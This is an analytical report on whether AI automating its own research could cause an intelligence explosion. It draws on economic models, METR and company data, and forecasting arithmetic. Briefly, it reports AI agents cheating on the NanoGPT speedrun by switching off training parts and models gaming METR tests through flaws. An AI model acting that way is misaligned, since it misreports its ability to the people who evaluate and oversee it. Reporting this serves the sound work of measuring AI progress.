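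Their first model treats computing power as a simple quantity. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

The second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. If the company gets 1,000 times as much computing power, but its best AI model also takes 1,000 times as much to train, it can't run any more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity here is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

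Both models describe the same history. In the first, companies bought more computing power as it got cheaper. In the second, experiments got more expensive because frontier AI models grew faster than the price of computing power fell, but companies kept paying for the experiments.

The table shows how much research effort would rise if AI labour grew 1,000-fold on the same chips, assuming labour and computing power initially matter equally.

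| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to the second model) | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.893 (first model, with chip prices calculated differently) | 16-fold | About 325-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
| 2.583 (first model) | 330-fold | No limit |

The third row comes from one of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran on their results. They describe its elasticity as similar to their main estimate but, unlike that estimate, it is below one. In their model, an elasticity below one rules out explosive growth unless a fixed number of human researchers could have produced it anyway, which they find implausible. But 16 times as much research effort would still be an enormous change. The exact value below one therefore matters a great deal for the next few years of progress, even though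 all such values have the same implication for explosive growth.

An elasticity of exactly one wouldn't guarantee acceleration either, because the returns to research would be multiplied by labour's share of the work. If the returns are 1.4 and the share is one half, the effective returns are 0.7, and progress slows down.

Neither estimate deserves much trust, and the second has a particularly serious problem. If research always gets a third as much computing power as training, then every company can always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, and the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, since the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into experiments implies that experiments got nine times as much as final training runs. The first model has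 better data, but its answer changed when the size of training runs was taken into account, which shouldn't have happened if the model were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

AI researchers might make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them better. If one experiment in ten teaches a company something useful, and better judgement makes it one in two, the same chips produce five times as much progress. The most that better judgement could achieve in this example is a tenfold gain, because every experiment would then be useful.

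Smaller experiments could help more. If a test that uses a thousandth of the computing power predicts what will happen in a full-sized model, the company can run a thousand small tests in place of one full-sized test. But this is also a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting full-sized results from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain doesn't affect whether growth becomes explosive.

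Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as they have in the past. This helps if the company can keep learning from models at today's level. If its experiments have to use models about as good as the latest frontier model, the efficiency gains go into making the models better, and the number of experiments stays the same. Together, the replies make it plausible that AI research could go several times faster on the same chips, and perhaps tens of times. They give weaker reason to expect acceleration to continue through many doublings.

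### Whether better algorithms need larger training runs

Small experiments are a good guide to what will work in large models only if an improvement helps both about equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted statistical models to historical data and found little sign that improvements had changed how performance grows with scale. It also estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

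Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period and measured how much computing power each improvement saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but using the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because some of them overlapped. They estimate that the improvements they couldn't test would multiply the saving by less than ten, so they can explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

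Most of the rest seems to come from replacing LSTMs, an older design for language models, with transformers, the design behind today's models. A transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better level. Extending this pattern to the size of training runs in 2023 gives transformers a 352-fold advantage. Balancing model size and the amount of training data better gives a further 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold.

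The 352-fold figure is extrapolated a long way from very small models, so a small error in the measured pattern would change it considerably. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the recent gains from training models to reason through problems at length. But the general finding, that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, seems solid. Cunningham and colleagues accept it, although it causes problems for their own calculations.

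If algorithms improved quickly partly because training runs kept growing, progress on a fixed supply of chips could be much slower. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research effort triples every year, as they assume, the returns to research would be about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier, instead of 1. Their 15% threshold also becomes less reliable, because it assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in computing power.

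The finding also means that some measures of progress are misleading. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that share the same improved design, each trained with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers. A company could report rapid efficiency gains without having discovered anything new.

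However, a fixed supply of chips wouldn't stop a company from switching to a design that works best at large scale. A company still training LSTMs in 2023 could have got the whole 352-fold gain by switching, without buying any more chips. Finding the next such design would be harder. The transformer's advantage was visible even in small tests, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that other designs might look unremarkable, or even worse than existing ones, until someone pays for a large test.

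Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because companies kept planning larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups with little computing power already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

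### Why the length of each step matters

Training time could slow the feedback loop even if experiments didn't. Eth and Davidson list it as a major obstacle and reply that more efficient training would take less time. But a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide each efficiency gain between training faster and training a better model. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can train a much better model in the usual three months, a somewhat better one in six weeks, or one like the last in about three weeks.

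Ord argues that the usual equations go wrong by leaving out the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. Improvements arrive in steps, but the equations treat progress as smooth, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. He compares this to a microphone near a loudspeaker, where the noise seems to rise smoothly but actually jumps each time the sound gets back to the microphone. Each step lasts about a tenth of a second if the two are 30 metres apart, while a step in AI research can take months or years.

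If *Aₙ* is the AI's ability after *n* steps, the loop becomes:

*Aₙ₊₁* = *Aₙ* + *f*(*Aₙ*)

The function *f* gives the improvement that an AI of a given ability can make. However fast *f* grows, a finite number of steps produces a finite amount of improvement. For ability to become infinite by some date, the AI would have to go round the loop infinitely many times before then. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

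- The lengths of all the steps add up to a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an infinite amount.

The first condition is surprisingly strict. Yudkowsky's steps of two years, one year, six months and so on meet it because each is half as long as the last. Steps of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to meet it. A hundred of these steps take about five years, a million take about 14, and the total grows without limit.

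The second condition is comparatively easy to meet, since adding the same small amount each time is enough. Growth to infinity depends much more on more frequent improvements than on bigger ones, although people usually picture an explosion as each AI improving on the last by a larger amount.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might shorten all of these generation times considerably, but each would probably still have some minimum length.

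Even if each step takes some minimum time, growth can still be extremely fast. For example, each step might take three months, with AI becoming twice as efficient in the first step, four times as efficient again in the second, eight times in the third, and so on. After one year, AI would be about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and after two years about 69 billion times. That is much faster than exponential growth, although efficiency never becomes infinite. No real system is likely to follow this pattern for long, but it shows that ruling out infinite efficiency doesn't usefully limit growth in the first year or two.

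### How an explosion would level off

Ord describes a less extreme course that he finds quite plausible, in four phases:

- Phase 0: people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the steps get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: the steps can't get any shorter. If each one still improves AI by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
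- Phase 3: AI approaches some ceiling, and progress levels off.

Suppose that AI efficiency keeps doubling, that the first doubling takes six months, and that each doubling takes 25% less time than the last until it reaches a minimum of one month. The first seven doublings would take about 21 months, and efficiency would then double every month. After 24 months, AI would be about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. Without the one-month minimum, efficiency would mathematically become infinite at that point. Every further year would bring 12 doublings, which would have taken six years at the original pace.

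How long phase 2 lasts depends on how high the ceiling is. Ord lists several limits that might stop an explosion before AI is close to perfect, which is sooner than some discussions assume. Some of these limits, such as the energy available from a single star, are too remote to matter for the next few decades. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.

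The limits that AI would reach before those of physics are more important. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best way to use such chips. Training data lacks much of what people know but never write down. Even unlimited computing power might not help with tasks whose results can't be scored reliably. An intelligence explosion could also end early because the AI that started it had weaknesses it couldn't fix, so two explosions that began with different AI systems might end with quite different capabilities.

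A ceiling might give little warning. In the simplest equation for levelling off, the growth rate is:

growth rate of *A* = *k*(1 − *A*/*K*)

Here *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling and *K* is the height of the ceiling. When AI is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 10%. If *A* was doubling every month early on, it would go from that point to halfway in about three months. Before the halfway point, observers could easily mistake the curve for one with no ceiling.

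Ord's result is a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on AI becoming infinitely capable by a particular date, but it rules out very little that governments need to worry about. He points out that AI research could run ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, and produce a decade of progress every year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect an explosion to fizzle out eventually, but they give it about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These are judgements that the evidence on experiments is too weak to confirm. But even an explosion with a minimum generation time and a fairly low ceiling could move much faster than governments. In the example with one-month steps, a rule that took two years to write during phase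 2 would be finished after 12 years' worth of progress.

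## What automation inside AI companies has done to the pace so far

AI agents now do a large share of the research at the leading AI companies, so the feedback loop should already have had some effect there. Most of the evidence comes from what the companies publish about themselves, and the rest from a few outside experiments. Most of it measures how much work AI does, which is much easier to count than how much AI speeds up the research.

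### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detail. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 people, staff reported a fourfold gain, but the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

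In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company searched internal records such as Slack messages and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, Claude led or did large parts under close direction. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

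The underlying change may have been less abrupt than the jump from 1% to 26%. If Claude was close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have been enough for it to lead all of them at about the same time. The index also doesn't measure speed. A task that Claude leads may take less time than before, or it may take just as long because the supervisor has to check everything.

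OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Willison (2026) notes that this figure was about $150 in July, and guesses that staff had just got access to GPT-6 Astra.

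Running time is a poor measure of results, since eight hours spent on a dead end still count as a full day's work. Over six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI itself says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

Anthropic's figures look better on this point. In May, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and the two companies' tasks may differ too much for a direct comparison.

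Naam used OpenAI's chart of success rates to argue that the company's AI is reliable only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. The chart is weak evidence for such an exact figure, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, and those tasks could well have a different success rate. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and if they give better agents harder work, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. The chart is better evidence for Naam's broader point that long research tasks still need supervision.

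### From more code to faster progress

Eight times as much code could mean much less than eight times as much progress. Kwa works through the reasons, using Anthropic's figure.

Some of the additional code adds no functionality. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code for a task as they did without it, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise becomes a 4.4-fold rise. Other code works but isn't worth much. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an Anthropic engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, but the company would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they aren't worth four years of research.

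Research also involves much more than programming. If AI helps only with code, a simple economic model gives the rise in a researcher's total output:

*U* = *M*^β

Here *M* is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of working time that programming used to take. If programming took half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code makes the researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive.

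This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as designing experiments. How well it does so has surprisingly little effect on Kwa's estimate, which stays between 2.75 and 2.91 as code goes from a moderately poor substitute to a moderately good one. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would produce eight times as much only if it had become extremely quick to write, which would leave them far more time for other work. The estimate does depend on researchers using their time sensibly, and some may write more code simply because doing it with AI is fun.

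Finally, researchers need computing power for their experiments. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

*speed of research* = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *C* is the growth in computing power. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive but have the same chips, research goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

| | Code taken at face value | Code 1.83 times as long for the same function |
|---|---|---|
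| Useful code | 8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Researcher's output | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Speed of research | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

Under these formulas, doubling the speed of research would take about 12 times as much useful code. Tripling the computing power would make research 1.6 times as fast without any help from AI, so a company that buys chips quickly can easily credit AI with too much of its speedup. Even the 1.8 figure is relative to what the same company would achieve today without AI. The gain over last year could be smaller, because improvements have become harder to find and some of the extra effort goes into finding them.

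Anthropic says that people already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue. AI could take over some of the reviewing too. In an Anthropic test on old code, an automated reviewer found about a third of the bugs that had later caused failures on the company's website.

### Trials with working developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

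METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and this time AI seemed to help. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because the developers who benefited most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

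Leaving out a few tasks of that kind could hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, but if the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured benefit is zero. METR thinks its results probably understate the true effect. Its first trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now, and neither trial covered research at an AI company.

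The gap between what people believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust surveys, including Anthropic's. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

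### Agents working alone

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up by nearly as much.

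AI agents have made only small gains on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the inefficiency. In this public contest to train a small language model quickly, volunteers have made 82 successive improvements since May 2024 and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used the contest for the experiment in which agents soon ran out of cheap improvements. The agents started from a recent record, and each run could cost up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Apparent gains from two older models turned out to be random noise. The agents also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

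METR (2026) defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become better value than the agent. The horizons of the agents it tested ranged from $0 to $3,300, while an estimated $250,000 of human effort went into the whole contest. But the agents worked alone, whereas researchers normally work with AI, and METR hadn't tested the newest models.

A 52-fold gain and a 1.5% gain in similar work may seem hard to reconcile. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. It does very well on a full tree, and badly on one where people have already taken most of the low apples. In their equation, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is:

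*share left* = λ*e*^(−*hx* − *ay*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*hx*)

λ is the share of improvements that agents can find. Spending on people is *x* and spending on agents is *y*, while *h* and *a* are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. The first term covers the improvements that both can find. The second covers those that only people can find, so spending more on agents does not reduce it.

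Suppose that agents can find 30% of the possible improvements, and that people find half of whatever is left each year. The agents quickly find their 30%, which would have taken people about six months. Progress then returns to its old pace because the same agents can find nothing more. If the next model can find half of the original improvements, progress jumps ahead by about another six months. With a new model of this kind every six months, the jumps would double the pace of progress, and an observer might not notice that it came in jumps. The speed-up would end once new models could no longer find more of the improvements than earlier ones.

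For the loop to sustain itself in this model, each doubling of the agents' time horizon would have to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many easy improvements remain. Agents have recently made some useful discoveries on problems that experts had already worked on. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program he had already tuned by hand. It kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. People have come up with the deeper ideas, such as Muon, a training method that made the NanoGPT speedrun 21% faster and later spread to much larger models. The two speedrun contributions by AI systems that Cunningham and Shetty describe each made it about 1% faster.

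The apple-picking model probably understates AI's total contribution, because it leaves out the help AI gives people. It also assumes a fixed set of improvements, whereas a discovery like Muon can open up many small ones that agents could then find. Still, the model explains why AI can do very well on a company's internal test yet add little to work that experts have refined for years.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

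Much research has no obvious measure of success, unlike making a program faster. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

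In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the contrast with Anthropic's project fits the pattern in the speedrun, with agents doing much better when they can use a score to check whether an idea worked.

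Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models seem to be improving and might already be useful as a second opinion, but these results are far from showing that they could run the research.

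Many researchers expected judgement to be the harder part to automate. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to interviews in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often thought having ideas would be harder to automate. Two said the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both.

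Most company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though sixteen expressed some technical doubts about explosive growth. These proportions don't represent AI researchers in general, because ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and people who agree to a long interview about this topic probably take it more seriously than most.

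The interviews also predate most of the automation that companies now report. A few participants described AI progressing from one- or two-hour programming tasks to handling research projects of 40 hours or more on its own. Models have since reached task lengths of about a work week on METR's tests, but they still need people to direct their research. Task length seems to be a weaker sign of automated research than those participants expected.

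### How much faster progress has become

In April, Anthropic said that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that the gains came mostly in engineering. In its August risk report, the company said its research was significantly faster because of AI but still not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), though METR's later assessment found a doubling.

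These claims are closer than they sound. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's calculation gives the same figure for the spring, before adjusting for wordy code. The match is partly luck, since METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the two estimates may not be independent, since Kwa works at METR. Still, a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times seems a reasonable estimate for Anthropic. Other companies may have gained more or less.

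AI didn't cause every recent acceleration in its own progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024. Anthropic's engineers each produced no more code that year than in 2021, and Claude still wrote very little of it, so coding agents can't have caused that change. Any effect they had would show up as a further acceleration in 2025 or 2026. Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

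The effect of the latest automation may not be visible yet. OpenAI's agents only began to work more hours than its researchers in the summer of 2026, and the median researcher's use of AI then roughly quadrupled within weeks. New methods have to be tested in experiments and then used in a large training run, so the first models to benefit fully from this extra labour may not appear until 2027.

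## How much is unknown about the frontier, and how much that matters

Every forecast of AI progress starts from an estimate of what the best systems can do now, and outsiders are finding that estimate harder to make. The strongest models pass most of the tests that researchers built to measure them, and AI companies keep some of their best models to themselves. An error in the estimate of current abilities matters a great deal for predictions about the next few months and much less for predictions about the end of the decade.

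### Models that have outgrown their tests

METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until November. Researchers can measure a model's 50% horizon well only with tasks that the model often fails. Near the top of the range, the estimate depends on a handful of results. If a test had ten tasks of 16 hours each, and success fell with task length at the rate METR usually finds, a model that solved five would have a horizon of 16 hours. Solving seven would raise the horizon to 43 hours, eight to 80 hours, and nine to about 205 hours.

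Cheating adds to the problem, because a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. If three of the nine successes came from cheating, not counting them would cut the horizon from 205 hours to 26. In June, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure gives the best guide to what a user would get, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly.

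*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method almost guarantees a continued trend, because a new model that solves just one more task will seem to stay on the line. This criticism applies mainly to the newest and strongest models, which forecasters care about most. If a test has 15 tasks for every doubling of task length, one more success in the middle of the range lengthens the horizon by about 5%. Near the top, where tasks run out, one more success can more than double the horizon, as in the ten-task example.

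Adding longer tasks helps, but it makes newer models harder to compare with older ones. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range again, and its title says that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgement, and models did worse than people on one of them, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

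A score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves them to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves its internal reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so that it can reuse earlier work. The better result was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. The lower score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, since the standard software doesn't favour any of them, but the higher score is a better guide to what OpenAI could do with the model.

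The same models look much weaker on other tests. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published results from long, realistic jobs in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, with an eight-hour limit per job. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law. GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%, but would have come first if the three fields where safety filters restricted the models were excluded. A company can turn off such filters for its own staff, so a public score can understate what the model does inside the company.

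A horizon of a work week and a score of 12% can both be accurate because METR tests mostly software skills, whereas a finance job in the SemiAnalysis test may require an agent to find what it needs among thousands of files. No single number describes the level of the frontier, and the right measure depends on what someone wants to predict.

Even a very rough measurement can settle some questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how long a task the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra solved so much of the test that the estimate ranges from eight minutes to an hour. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. Even the low estimate of eight minutes passes that mark more than a year early.

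### What companies keep to themselves

The public couldn't use Anthropic's best models during METR's investigation. The Indian Express lists three, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. Suppose outsiders see each model six months after its developer starts using it, and horizons double every four months. The best public model then has a horizon about a third as long as the best internal one. If the delay stays at six months, it only makes every projected date six months too late, and the measured doubling time is still correct.

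A growing delay is more misleading than a constant one. Suppose the delay grows from three months to nine over a year. The public then sees only six months of the company's progress during that year, so progress looks half as fast as it is. The company could double its pace without any change in the public trend. CSET warned that faster research could widen the gap between internal and public models. If it did, outsiders could lose track of the frontier just as progress began to accelerate.

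Something similar may already have happened on a smaller scale. Zvi writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

Outside evaluators usually get only brief access. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and evaluated it on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's later investigation was much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

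Even then, METR couldn't estimate the pace precisely. Using benchmark scores, it estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Across that range, the past year brought between 13 and 35 months of progress at the old pace. When METR included every developer's models, its estimate was 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

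According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. This weakens the objection that Anthropic progressed faster just by buying more compute, though the company also uses compute to run experiments and AI agents.

AI companies' public statements can understate their progress as well as exaggerate it. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions in METR's report make it harder to check, but defends them because the details could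 help other companies speed up. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public unable to tell how much of METR's conclusion rests on evidence and how much on judgement.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as a full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's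 staff put their own gain at 12 times, which would make it worth giving up 92% of the team. Losing colleagues has other drawbacks, and the two companies' models differ, but the size of the gap suggests that people give more sober estimates when asked about trade-offs than when asked about productivity.

Naam, who argues that AI is much weaker at real work than on benchmarks, relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed data. The best evidence of rapid acceleration comes from Anthropic, while much of the best evidence against it comes from other companies, so both sets of evidence could be accurate for the companies they cover.

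### What a wrong starting level does to a forecast

A worked example shows how much the starting level matters. Suppose someone wants to know when AI will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, which is one working month. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

*months to wait* = log₂(167 / *current horizon in hours*) × *doubling time in months*

The table compares a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates, with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured over the longer period from 2019.

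| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Wait if each takes 4 months | Wait if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.4 | 21.5 months | 37.7 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 23.7 months |
| 40 hours (the work week reported in November) | 2.1 | 8.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 64 hours | 1.4 | 5.5 months | 9.7 months |

If the best estimate is 16 hours but the true level is four times higher or lower, the forecast date shifts by the time two doublings take, which is eight months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. The shift is the same however far away the target is, even if the forecast is for when AI will do year-long tasks.

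The further away a target is, the more an error in the doubling time changes its forecast date. Starting from 16 hours, a doubling time of seven months rather than four delays month-long tasks by about ten months and year-long tasks (2,000 hours) by 21 months. Once a target is more than about three to five doublings away, uncertainty about the doubling time matters more than a fourfold error in the starting level.

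Not knowing the current level therefore does the most harm to decisions with short deadlines. A company that needs a year to prepare for month-long tasks has enough time if the horizon is now 16 hours, even at the faster rate. If the horizon is really 64 hours, the company is already more than six months late. For someone asking whether such systems will exist by 2030, the answer is the same in every row, as long as the trend holds.

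The starting level also affects how soon the trend might break. If AI gets much more useful for research once it can do tasks of a certain length, a forecast that underestimates today's level could also predict the change in pace too late. The formula leaves this out because it treats the level and the rate as independent.

The dates in the table are forecasts of when AI will reach each time horizon, not of when an intelligence explosion will happen. AI could reach a one-month horizon while still choosing poor research directions, or while its experiments still took months. The forecasts help people plan for the ability itself, for example by estimating when unsupervised AI will be able to complete a large software project or a long cyberattack.

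### Whether anyone would see an explosion coming

A doubled pace of progress could be the beginning of an explosion or just a faster version of ordinary progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a reproduction number:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

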